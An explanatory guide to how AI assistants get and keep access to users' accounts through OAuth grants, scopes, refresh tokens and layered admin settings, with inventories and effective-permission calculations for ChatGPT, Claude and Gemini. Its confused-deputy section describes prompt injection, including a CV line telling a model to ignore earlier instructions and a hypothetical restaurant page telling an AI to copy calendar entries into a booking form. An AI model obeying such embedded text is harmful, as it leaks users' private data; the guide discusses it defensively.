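# Permissions for AI assistants that work across apps, devices and background tasks

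## Terms and ideas behind delegated permissions

With delegated permission, a person lets software use an account without handing over the account itself. Photo-printing services and calendar apps have relied on it for well over a decade, and AI assistants now rely on it to read mail, edit files or make bookings. Most of the vocabulary predates these assistants, and some of the main ideas date from the shared computers of the 1970s.

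### One request

Suppose someone types "find a free evening and book a table for six" into a phone app. The person typing is the user. The phone app is a surface, a place where a person encounters or starts an assistant. A browser panel or a team's chat channel would be another surface, and the same assistant may be available through all of them. The assistant has to check a calendar and then make a reservation, so it is working as an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as replying with text. The service that holds the calendar account, such as Google, is a provider, and the restaurant's booking service is a second provider. The agent reaches each provider through a connector, the link that lets it read from an account or act in it.

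*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as one more client application, subject to the same checks as a web or phone app. Connectors between agents and services have been slow to add such checks. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used connector format, began without any authentication and gained an authorization framework only in its March 2025 revision. Its July 2026 specification lists "authorization hardening" among its changes.

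### How the assistant gets into the calendar

That framework builds on OAuth, the usual way for users to give one company's software access to their account at another. Before OAuth, users gave the software their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, lists the problems with this. The app had to store the password, and users couldn't limit which parts of the account it could access or for how long. They could cut off one app only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one app exposed everything the password protected.

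OAuth puts two things in the password's place: a grant, which is a recorded permission for a piece of software to use an account, and a token, the digital credential that the software presents to use the grant. For the dinner, the exchange runs like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the user's browser to the provider's authorization server. The request carries an identifier for the assistant, a return address and the scopes it wants. A scope is the part of a grant that says which data and actions it covers.
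2. The provider has the user log in on its own page, so the assistant never handles the password. It then shows a consent screen with the app's name and the requested scopes. As Google's *How user authorization works* explains, a request for several scopes puts a checkbox beside each.
3. If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
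4. The assistant's own server exchanges the code, along with proof of which client it is, for an access token. The detour keeps the token itself out of the browser, where other software might pick it up.
5. The assistant presents the access token with every calendar request. The provider checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request, and then answers.

To find a free evening for the dinner, the agent needs very little access. Google's *CalendarScopes* lists seventeen scopes for its calendar, one of which covers only the user's availability. With that scope, the agent could see that Thursday is free without seeing what the user is doing on Wednesday. Another scope lets an app see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access. No scope is limited to adding events, so an agent that can add the dinner to one of the user's existing calendars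 can also change what is already there. Providers design scopes to suit many apps, so the available scopes may not match what a particular task needs.

The checkboxes also offer less choice than they seem to. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who connect Google apps and see a message that ChatGPT needs all requested permissions to try again and choose "Select all" on Google's screen. In that case the developer who wrote the request has set the scope, and the user can only accept or refuse it as a whole.

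### Access after the user has gone

Access tokens expire quickly. The token in Hardt's worked example lasts an hour, and Microsoft's own tokens last about as long. With only an access token, the agent would lose access to the calendar before the guests had replied.

In step 4, however, the provider may also issue a refresh token, a long-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. The assistant sends it to the authorization server, never to the calendar. The new access token can have the same scope as the original grant or a narrower one, but not a wider one. The user takes no part in the exchange. Google says refresh tokens work "even when the user is not present", and gives the example of a text-message reminder for a meeting scheduled at the last minute. Microsoft's refresh tokens typically last 90 days. Hardt also allows a provider to issue a replacement whenever the software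 uses a refresh token, so access can continue after a single refresh token expires.

Continued access is useful if a restaurant is full and the agent needs to watch for cancellations overnight. A background task is work the agent does on a schedule or after the user has left. The OAuth exchange doesn't tie a token's lifetime to the task that prompted it, and the grant doesn't record that task. A standing permission is access that stays available between tasks until it expires or someone removes it, and an ordinary calendar connection usually creates one. The user can end it by revocation, which means withdrawing the grant or token so that it no longer works.

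The consent screen is not much help in spotting this. Microsoft's version includes the line "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", the plain-language label for a scope named *offline_access*. Microsoft notes that this line currently appears on all its consent pages, even for sign-in methods that never produce a refresh token, so users cannot tell from the screen whether the app will keep its access.

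An agent can also run unattended under its own identity instead of a user's. Google offers service accounts, which belong to an application rather than a person and involve no user consent. Microsoft has a comparable class of permissions that an administrator grants directly to background services. When an agent uses a person's token instead, the provider's logs often show its actions as that person's. Credentials that name the agent would fix this.

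### Least privilege

The standard answer to how much access the dinner agent should have is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. They offered their design principles as warnings more than as absolute rules. Under this principle, the dinner agent should get the availability scope rather than the one that lets it delete every calendar.

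The principle assumes that somebody knows in advance what the job requires. For an ordinary app, the developer does. Google advises developers whose apps save events not to request calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar". The code behind that button does one thing, and a reviewer could read it and list every call the app will make to the calendar, at least until the next update. Even if the developer has requested too wide a scope, a correctly working app uses only the part its code calls for.

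An agent works out its steps as it goes. South contrasts a button click, which is a clear and auditable sign of intent, with the typed requests, forwarded email threads and scanned invoices that people give to agents. The agent has to infer from these both what the user wants and how much authority the user meant to hand over. "Find a free evening" doesn't specify whether a tentative hold counts as busy, or whether the agent may move a haircut to clear Thursday. "Book" doesn't specify whether the agent may pay a deposit. Two runs of the same request may come out differently, and no one can tell beforehand from the code what the agent will do. An agent may therefore use, for reasons nobody anticipated, part of a scope that would probably stay unused in an ordinary app.

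According to South, granting a flexible agent access in advance conflicts with least privilege. The agent stalls partway through a task if it has too little access, but giving it enough for anything it might try violates the principle. One attempt to ease this conflict is attenuation, which lets authority be narrowed each time it is passed on but never widened.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

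Even a program with well-limited access can end up using it for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff had licensed it to write to files in its home directory so that it could save them there. The company's billing records were in the same system directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered the billing file, and let it write over the bills.

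Every component had worked as its designers intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence it held from the system, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone leads it to use its legitimate authority to do something for them that they have no authority to do themselves.

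Least privilege would have helped here, but only partly. The compiler held a licence for a whole directory when it needed only one file, the statistics file. A licence for that file alone would have protected the bills, but Hardy points out that the statistics need protection too. If a user had named the statistics file as the output, the compiler would still have wiped it. His remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that carries permission to use that file. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output, the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics, and neither capability would give access to the bills.

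An AI agent is much more exposed to the same trick. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

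The weakness arises because the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command, looks similar. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. David C argues that language models have no such separation, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. Training a model to put the developer's instructions first, or marking outside text as data, can make an attack harder but can't rule it out. His argument is based on how the models are designed rather than on measurements, and he sees a good chance, though not a certainty, that the problem will never be completely fixed.

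In the dinner example, the agent reads restaurant pages to choose a restaurant, and one of them might contain hidden text telling any AI reader to copy the user's calendar entries into the "special requests" box of the booking form. The page's author cannot open the calendar, but the agent can both read it and fill in the form. Tymshare's compiler was misdirected through a single input, a file name, whereas almost anything an agent reads could misdirect it. David C estimates the harm by supposing that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. By that test the availability scope is useful, since even the most hostile page could get only the user's busy hours from the calendar.

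### Reach, asking and duration

Separate settings govern what an assistant can access, when it must ask for permission, and how long its access lasts. The three are easy to confuse, but changing one setting usually leaves the others unchanged.

What an assistant can reach depends on the scopes in the grant and on what the connector is built to do. A separate setting controls when the assistant must ask first. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, from strictest to loosest: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". Under "Always ask", ChatGPT requests approval before it reads app information or changes anything. At the stricter levels, the user sees an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*, these settings "do not grant an app new access."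 They don't remove access either. A user who switches to "Always ask" may believe that the assistant can now do less in the calendar, but the token's scope hasn't changed. In step 5, the calendar provider checks the token's scope and expiry but doesn't check whether anyone saw a prompt, so a thief who copied the token could use it without triggering one.

Some providers ask the user for confirmation themselves. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, when a user trades assets through a plugin, the financial provider controls the confirmation flow and requires explicit approval for each transaction, whatever app permission the user has saved. This is more robust than a prompt in the assistant's own software because a mistake in the assistant's settings does not switch it off.

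Duration is the easiest of the three to forget because nothing on the screen changes as time passes. A refresh token can still work after the user has refused every prompt for a month, and closing the phone app does not remove it. If a restaurant table becomes available at three in the morning, the agent may well have valid access to the calendar and the booking service, with nobody awake to answer a prompt. Whether it books, waits or gives up then depends on a setting the user may have chosen weeks earlier, on a different device or app, with another task in mind.

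## How assistants spread across apps, devices and background tasks

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as a web page with a text box. Subscribers can now start work in it from a phone, a browser panel, a Slack channel or a car, and much of that work runs on OpenAI's computers instead of their own. Assistants from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have spread in similar ways. The companies mostly expanded one product at a time, and the products often had separate histories and settings. In 2026, some of the companies began combining their products.

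### OpenAI

OpenAI had already merged some products in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The agent combined ordinary chat with a research tool and Operator, which could use websites for the user (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*). Later that year, OpenAI released Atlas, a separate browser with ChatGPT built in, and in February 2026 it released a separate desktop app for Codex, its coding agent.

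On March 19, 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in a memo that the company was "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks" (a stack is the layers of software beneath a product). She wrote that this fragmentation was slowing the company down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT superapp, ‘AI research intern’* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the browser into one desktop app. The published parts of the memo don't mention what the products could access.

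On April 22, before the merged app was ready, OpenAI introduced another kind of assistant, the workspace agent, which a team builds once and shares. Workspace agents run in the cloud, on a schedule or when someone writes to them in Slack, a team chat app, and they keep files and memory between jobs. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers employees' questions in Slack channels and files a ticket when it finds a new problem.

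OpenAI released the merged app on July 9 along with ChatGPT Work, an agent for tasks that may take hours. Work can run a task once, on a schedule, or when something happens, such as an email arriving. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) also announced that the Codex app would become the new ChatGPT desktop app, the old desktop app would continue as ChatGPT Classic, and Atlas would close. Atlas had lasted ten months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). People who had the Codex app received the new one as an ordinary update, so a program they had installed for writing code could now also work through their email and documents. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs the agent's users to Work.

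On September 29 OpenAI launched dots, agents that stay active between tasks. Each dot has its own cloud computer and, with permission, can also work on its owner's laptop. Owners can message or call their dot in ChatGPT, or reach it in Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it keeps its knowledge of a project across these apps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help.

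Dots reached the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2. According to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news item, they can also take calls through Apple CarPlay, and some subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan can text them. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so users can copy them in on messages.

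### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

In January 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, launched Claude Cowork, which applied parts of its programming tool, Claude Code, to office work. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* describes Chat, Cowork and Code as three modes of one app. Cowork and Code run on the same engine, but Cowork can open only the folders that the user shares with it, while Code has full access to the file system and the terminal, where it can run commands. Scheduled Cowork tasks ran only while the app was open, and missed tasks ran later, but Code sessions in the cloud continued after the app was closed.

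Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that clicks, types and fills in forms using the user's existing logins. Its conversations were once separate from those in the Claude apps, but Anthropic then turned its side panel into a Cowork session. Sessions now belong to the user's account rather than to one device, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, so someone can begin a task in a browser tab and continue it on a phone. Users can also dispatch Cowork tasks from a phone. Anthropic has since merged chat with Cowork, and in October 2026 it moved tasks to the cloud. That month it also released a research preview of an always-on agent, Claude Duet, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

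Google began with Gemini Agent, which handled multi-step tasks inside the Gemini app from November 2025. Its later Gemini Spark works in Google's cloud, even when the user's laptop is closed or their phone is locked, and connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets with "zero setup required", according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), published on July 29. Two days later, Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) reported that US users could also let Spark work through their browser, using their signed-in accounts and the passwords saved there. Browser access can extend Spark's reach beyond Google's own services to a bank, an employer's website or anything else the user logs in to.

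Bannerman's *How many products does Microsoft have named 'Copilot'?* counts at least 75 things with that name, including apps, features, platforms, a keyboard key, a category of laptops and a tool for building more Copilots. Bannerman couldn't find a complete list, even from Microsoft, so he compiled one from product pages, launch announcements and marketing materials.

The count of names is good evidence of confusing branding, but it doesn't show how many assistants a company's staff use, which of them can change anything, or which share a login and a history. A keyboard key, for instance, has no access of its own. The count can also be too low, because one name may cover several surfaces. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, ChatGPT Work can directly open files on the user's computer in the desktop app but not on a phone.

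### Why the surfaces multiplied

OpenAI's separate products came partly from how it organised its work. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas browser* (2026) describes a year of standalone releases that didn't always appeal to users and fragmented the company. Simo presented the merger as a normal change, writing in a public post that TechSpot quoted that companies alternate between exploring and refocusing. On May 16 OpenAI put ChatGPT, Codex and its developer tools under one product team, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog and so a weaker source. The merged app followed eight weeks later.

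Assistants also spread because they are more useful where a person's data already is. Google holds its users' mail and documents, so Spark needs no setup for them. OpenAI has to reach most such data through other companies. In March it had more than 300 app integrations, but the partner companies had limited what these could do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026). By late September Riley put the number of apps within reach at over 4,000. A browser panel can work without a partner's cooperation because it uses sites the user is already signed in to, and their operators don't have to build or approve anything. Anthropic recommends Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards, older systems and supplier websites that have no connector.

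Background tasks also need a computer that stays on. A sleeping laptop can't monitor an inbox, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes agents that need to run reliably for days. Once the work happens in the cloud, a phone or a Slack channel only has to carry instructions and results, which makes it much easier to add another app or device. The cloud computer may also have its own logins. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps separate cookies and continues running after the user has switched off every device. Signing out of a website on a laptop therefore won't necessarily sign out the cloud browser.

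Software makers have also added assistants to their existing products. Adobe Acrobat has one that answers questions about PDFs, and Zoom has one that answers questions from a meeting's transcript. These come with the software, so an office can end up with several without anyone deciding to get one. Each works mainly with the material in its own app, so people who want to combine material from different apps still have a reason to connect a general assistant to all of them.

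### Making an inventory

Someone responsible for an assistant needs to know where it runs before they can check what it may do there. A simple way to find out is to make a table with one row per surface and answer five questions in each row:

- **Where does it run?** On a person's device, closing the laptop may stop it. In the cloud, it probably won't.
- **Whose account does it use?** It might be one person's login, a shared account or an account that belongs to the agent.
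- **What starts it?** Besides a typed request, this could be a schedule, an incoming message or the agent's own search for something to do.
- **What does it remember?** This includes saved conversations, stored files and anything it has learned about its users.
- **Who owns it?** This should be a named person who can explain what the agent is for and stop it.

Suppose the operations manager of a small company uses Claude in Chrome to collect invoices from suppliers' websites. She also has a ChatGPT Work task that drafts a reply whenever a customer emails, and she has built a workspace agent that answers colleagues' questions in Slack. Her first three rows might look like this:

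| Surface | Where it runs | Whose account | What starts it | What it remembers | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome side panel | Acts in her browser | Her logins on the suppliers' websites | Her typed request | The conversation, in her Claude history | The manager |
| ChatGPT Work email task | OpenAI's cloud | Her Gmail, through a connector | A new email that meets a condition she set | Its instructions and the chat, which syncs to her other devices | The manager |
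| Workspace agent in Slack | OpenAI's cloud | Unknown: hers or each colleague's? | A message in Slack | Its files and what it has learned from the team | The manager, with no deputy |

Outsiders can trigger the second assistant in the table, because anyone who knows the email address can send it something to read. The unknown in the third row is worth resolving before anyone else uses the agent. If the agent works through the manager's connections, a colleague might get an answer drawn from a file that only the manager is allowed to open. The agent could also keep running after the manager leaves the company, so a second person needs to know how to stop it.

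A product needs two rows if any of the questions has two different answers for it. For example, ChatGPT Work in the desktop app can run a task either on the user's computer or in the cloud. A dot that its owner reaches by chat, phone and Slack gets three rows, even though the same cloud computer does all the work. When someone shares a scheduled Work task, the recipient sets up a separate copy that uses the recipient's own connected apps, so that copy needs its own row and its own owner.

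Some products help with the search. ChatGPT has a Scheduled page for tasks that run without a new request, and oaoage describes a new screen that shows what a dot is watching and working on. Each list covers only its own product, so whoever makes the inventory also has to check browser extensions, phones, team channels and installed apps. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the new app can be installed alongside ChatGPT Classic, so a computer may have both.

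Each row should also carry the date when someone last checked it. An inventory from June 2026 would have included Atlas but not ChatGPT Work or dots. New surfaces can also appear without anyone at the company deciding to add them. On November 18 OpenAI made dots available by default to eligible Enterprise workspaces, the accounts it runs for large organisations, unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The argument for keeping an inventory rests on common sense, not measured results, but making one takes little work and the later checks depend on knowing which surfaces exist.

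### One assistant or several

If one app could replace all these surfaces, the manager would have fewer settings to learn and one history to search when something went wrong. An assistant with access to several apps can also catch conflicts that an assistant limited to one would miss. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, tested a dot that had access to his email and Slack. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't yet read.

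OpenAI's merged app still has several histories and sets of controls. Codex's history is separate from the rest of ChatGPT's. Administrators have separate controls for the cloud and desktop versions of both Work and Codex, so switching off one version can leave the others running. When Work launched, conversations started on a phone or the web didn't appear in the desktop version. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation as an example of a failed attempt to clarify the product. OpenAI has since made cloud conversations sync.

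Shipper also found that dots made ChatGPT more complicated. Both he and his dot lost track of whether the dot should be working on its own computer, in the browser inside his main conversation, or in a separate conversation it had started. He was testing an early version and expected OpenAI to fix many of the faults within weeks. Still, having everything in one app hadn't made it clear where the work was happening, which is the first question in the inventory.

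Having many assistants can also be confusing. Riedesser, in *AI is overcrowding the smartphone; simplicity will fuel adoption*, complains that phones now host several at once, each with its own wake word and strengths, and that users have to remember which one to use for each task. He gives no data, and he founded a company that would benefit from his proposed solution, a separate device for AI.

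The main argument for separate assistants is that they can keep access and memory apart. David C's test for prompt injection, which assumes that an attacker controls all of an agent's tools, shows why this might be safer. Suppose one assistant reads suppliers' websites and another handles payroll. Hidden text on a supplier's page can misdirect the first assistant, but it has no payroll records to leak. If the company merges the two and keeps both kinds of access, the same text could cause the combined assistant to leak salaries.

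OpenAI has sometimes built this kind of separation into its products. It launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off, which the MIT AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* lists among the product's safety measures. The agent's cloud browser also cannot access passwords saved in the user's own browser. But a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its owner, so OpenAI has moved away from separating memory. These choices show what OpenAI's designers considered prudent at the time, but they don't show how much harm separation prevents.

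Separate apps don't guarantee separate access. If the manager connects two assistants to the same Gmail account with the same scopes, a hostile email can do as much damage through either of them. She also has two standing permissions to track and eventually withdraw. The evidence on both sides is thin. It is mostly one reviewer's experience, the companies' own accounts and reasoning about how attacks work, with no direct comparison of merged and separate assistants. The reasoning about attacks seems strongest to me, and it concerns what an agent can reach, whether or not it has its own app.

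A company can therefore give its staff one app and still keep riskier jobs separate. Alongside dots, OpenAI previewed specialist agents, each with its own identity and credentials, that an employer sets up for a single job such as processing invoices. The manager could talk to such an agent in the same app as her other assistants, while its account could access the suppliers' invoices but not the payroll.

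## Working out what an assistant can do on each surface

The next step is to work out the assistant's effective permission for each row of the inventory, meaning what it can actually do there once every layer of settings has taken effect. These settings are rarely in one place. A company's administrator controls some of them, the mail or calendar provider holds others, and the person who built the agent may have chosen the rest.

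### The calculation

Start with the provider's grant and call the actions it allows G. Suppose a calendar grant lets an assistant view, add, edit, share and delete. Next, remove whatever the organisation has disabled. If the company permits everything except deletion, its set of permitted actions, O, has four members. Then remove whatever the surface cannot perform. If the phone app has no way to share a calendar, sharing is missing from the surface's set, S. The assistant on the phone can view, add and edit. In symbols:

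E = G ∩ O ∩ S

E is the effective permission, and ∩ means intersection, so an action is allowed only if it is in all three sets. If an administrator enables deletion, an assistant whose grant doesn't cover it still can't delete anything.

The order doesn't change the answer, but it is useful to begin with the grant because the provider enforces it, whereas the assistant's maker usually enforces the other limits in its own software. A stolen token would therefore allow everything in G, so it is worth recording G as well as E. In the calendar example, the assistant's token allows sharing and deleting, which the assistant can't currently do on the phone.

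Each member of a set should specify the account and the data as well as the action. Reading the manager's mail and reading the support team's mail are different members, even though both use the same button. Some controls are this specific. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), an administrator can restrict an email tool to sending only to addresses in an approved domain, which keeps "send a message" in the set but narrows the permission.

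The last step is to apply the approval settings, which divide E into U, the actions that run without asking, and A, the actions for which the assistant asks first. Moving an action from A to U doesn't change E. The line between U and A can be unclear if the user lets the product decide which actions are low-risk. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may deny some requests instead of showing a prompt. A cautious reviewer would count an action in U if it might run without a prompt.

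An assistant with several surfaces or accounts needs this calculation once per row. Its total exposure, T, is the union of the results, which means everything that appears in at least one of them:

T = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

A single "no" in a row blocks an action there, but the assistant can still take the action if any other row allows it. For example, an administrator may switch off sending mail in a chat app, but the assistant can still send mail if it also has a browser panel that can open the webmail page and press Send.

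According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, an agent asked to use Gmail or Google Docs in its web browser may do so even when the user has disconnected the corresponding app in Gemini. The agent's browser also saves sign-in cookies for later sessions, so it can still have access after the task ends.

Browser panels tend to have the largest G of any row because they have no consent screen and no scope. The user's login serves as the grant, so the website allows the assistant whatever it allows the user. The limits have to come from O and S. Organisations that use Claude in Chrome can restrict it to approved sites or block particular ones, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Anthropic also lists actions that are prohibited even if the user has allowed them, such as making purchases and permanently deleting files.

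It seems safer to subtract only the blocked sites from S and treat the other items on the list as helpful but uncertain, because Anthropic's guide doesn't explain how the company enforces each one. The list also includes completing instructions found in emails or web content. That is prompt injection, which David C argued developers can make harder but can't rule out.

The union can also include accounts that the company doesn't manage. An employee might connect a company mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, where the company's ChatGPT settings don't apply. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block such connections for certain apps, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. The block stops new connections but doesn't automatically disconnect existing ones, so somebody still has to look for those.

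### ChatGPT's six layers

OpenAI packages many of ChatGPT's connections to outside services as plugins. A plugin can contain apps, which are connectors to services such as Gmail, and skills, which are written instructions for a task. In a company's or school's workspace, six layers affect what a member can do with a plugin:

| Layer | What it decides | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin installation | Whether the member has the package | O |
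| Workspace app settings | Whether the workspace can use the app | O |
| Role controls | Whether this member's role can use the app | O |
| Provider authorization | Which account the app can use, and with what scopes | G |
| Action controls | Which of the app's reads and writes are available | O |
| App permissions | When ChatGPT asks first | Divides E into U and A |

The surface appears here in status labels rather than as a separate layer. For example, OpenAI uses the label "Desktop only" for apps that need the desktop app.

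A plugin's presence in the menu is weak evidence of G or E. OpenAI notes that a plugin does not itself grant access to an outside system, so a member may have the Gmail plugin installed but be unable to read any messages through it. Disabling an app blocks the actions that depend on it but may leave the plugin installed, along with any skills that work without the app.

OpenAI describes provider authorization and action controls as separate checks, though they are easy to confuse because both seem to determine whether an assistant may, for example, send mail. Approving a scope at the provider doesn't automatically enable a new action in ChatGPT, and changing the policy on future actions doesn't revoke the provider authorization.

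The difference matters most with Microsoft's services, where some actions need an administrator's approval for the whole organisation. That administrator may not be the person who runs ChatGPT. Microsoft's confirmation screen has no checkbox for each permission, so the administrator must accept or cancel the whole request, which can cover several apps. If the company later disables a single Teams action, O gets smaller but the grant at Microsoft stays the same.

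O can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. According to OpenAI, when an administrator enables both reads and writes for an app, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables any actions later added to that app. The administrator can choose "Disable new actions" instead, but this leaves all existing actions on. O also depends on the plan, since the Google Drive app's newer actions for Docs, Sheets and Slides are off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers but on by default for Business customers. An effective-permission calculation therefore needs a date, as the inventory does.

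The ChatGPT family doesn't share one set of controls, so a company that restricts one surface may leave another unrestricted. The app permissions in the table apply to ChatGPT conversations. Workspace agents use settings chosen by whoever built the agent, within the workspace's policies. Controls on a company's custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex when a programmer uses it from the command line or a code editor.

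Even OpenAI's descriptions aren't always consistent. According to one passage of the whitepaper, ChatGPT requires the user to confirm every write to an outside service, but according to another, administrators can let it ask only before important or sensitive actions. OpenAI is also describing its own controls, with no independent test to support its account, so it makes sense to try the settings out. OpenAI recommends that after a policy change, a member make fresh requests for one permitted item and one restricted item. Two items are a small sample, but the test can reveal a setting that never took effect. It needs repeating on each surface, because passing in the chat window doesn't show that the settings work in Slack or Codex.

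### Data the assistant has already copied

Action controls limit what an assistant can fetch, but they may not limit its use of data it already has. Until recently, ChatGPT could sync with services such as Google Drive, copying selected content into a search index that OpenAI stored. OpenAI warned administrators that restrictions on live actions might not limit what ChatGPT retrieved from the index, and vice versa. ChatGPT could still quote a file from its index after an administrator had disabled file reading in the Drive app. An index like this therefore needs to be counted separately when working out what an assistant can do.

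OpenAI has since retired sync, with the administrator-managed kind ending in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*. Administrators who set up restrictions before then should check them again, because the live app may be able to reach a folder they left out of the index. Files can also still be copied into a workspace agent, which can hold up to 10 GB of attachments. Narrowing the agent's access to Drive wouldn't remove a file that its builder had already uploaded.

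### The same agent in ChatGPT and Slack

The operations manager couldn't complete the third row of her inventory because she didn't know whether her workspace agent in Slack used her account or each colleague's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* partly answers this. For each app, the builder chooses between an end-user account, where everyone who runs the agent signs in as themselves, and an agent-owned account, a shared connection that needs no sign-in during the run. An agent in ChatGPT can use the requester's own connection where the app supports it, but in Slack all of the agent's apps must use shared connections. Her Slack agent is therefore using either her account, if she connected it, or one set up for the purpose, rather than each colleague's.

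OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) gives a technical reason: Slack "cannot pause the run to authenticate each invoking user." A colleague who hasn't connected a mailbox can stop and sign in when using ChatGPT, but in Slack the agent must start with a connection that already works. This limit doesn't rule out having colleagues link their accounts beforehand, which would in principle make the pause unnecessary.

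An agent moved from ChatGPT to Slack may have fewer features but not necessarily less access, because it can end up acting through somebody else's account. OpenAI warns builders that using a personal account this way can let other people access its data and take actions through it. The company recommends a service account with access to only what the agent needs. Administrators can also restrict which members may publish agents with shared connections.

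It also helps to check who can start the agent. In a Slack channel, the builder can have it respond to every message or only when someone mentions it, and its replies may be visible to people who didn't ask. In ChatGPT, the builder can share an agent with individuals and groups. Most of the layers in this section narrow access as they combine, but a person who has access to a shared agent from several sources gets the highest level among them. Removing someone from one group may therefore not change their access.

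Builders can narrow an agent's actions with constraints, such as a rule that it may send mail only within the company. These rules apply to the agent's requests and don't filter the data that comes back. OpenAI gives the example of a rule against searching email for "confidential". The agent could still receive an email containing that word through another permitted search. A constraint on sending is therefore more reliable than one on search terms, at least for keeping particular messages private.

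### Claude's cloud sessions and the user's computer

With Claude, what the surface can do may change while a task is running. Claude Cowork sessions in the cloud run on Anthropic's servers, and since October 6, 2026 people on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have had no setting to run new Cowork tasks only on their own computer. Their folders are still on that computer, though, and so are the browser and any connectors to local programs. A cloud session reaches these through the Claude desktop app. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* describes what works in each situation:

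| Capability | In the desktop app | From web or phone, desktop app open | From web or phone, desktop app closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (non-local) connectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Files in connected folders | Yes | Only if the session began on the desktop or is a scheduled task | No |
| Local connectors | Yes | Yes, through the desktop app | No |
| Operating a browser | Yes | Yes, through the desktop app | No |
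| Clicking and typing on the computer's screen | Yes, where the plan allows it | Yes, through the desktop app | No |

"Open" here means open on the computer that holds the files. The Chrome side panel is a partial exception to the last column. Claude can read the current tab there without the desktop app, but it needs the app to operate a browser as part of a task.

Closing the laptop therefore removes only part of Claude's access. The session keeps running, and although it can no longer read a local spreadsheet, it can still use its ordinary connectors, which might include the owner's mail.

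The same scheduled task can have different effective permissions from one night to the next. A task that prepares a sales summary at 2 a.m. can read the connected folders if its owner left the desktop app open on a computer that is awake, but runs without them if she closed the app. Someone testing at a desk in the afternoon would see only the task with folder access, while someone testing from a phone might see only the task without it. The case with the app open matters more for a safety review because it gives the task more permissions. The other case shows what the assistant can still do when the owner thinks she has switched it off.

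A phone may also control work on another device. The user can start a session on the desktop and steer it from the phone while the desktop app stays open, so anyone who picks up the unlocked phone could direct work in the computer's connected folders.

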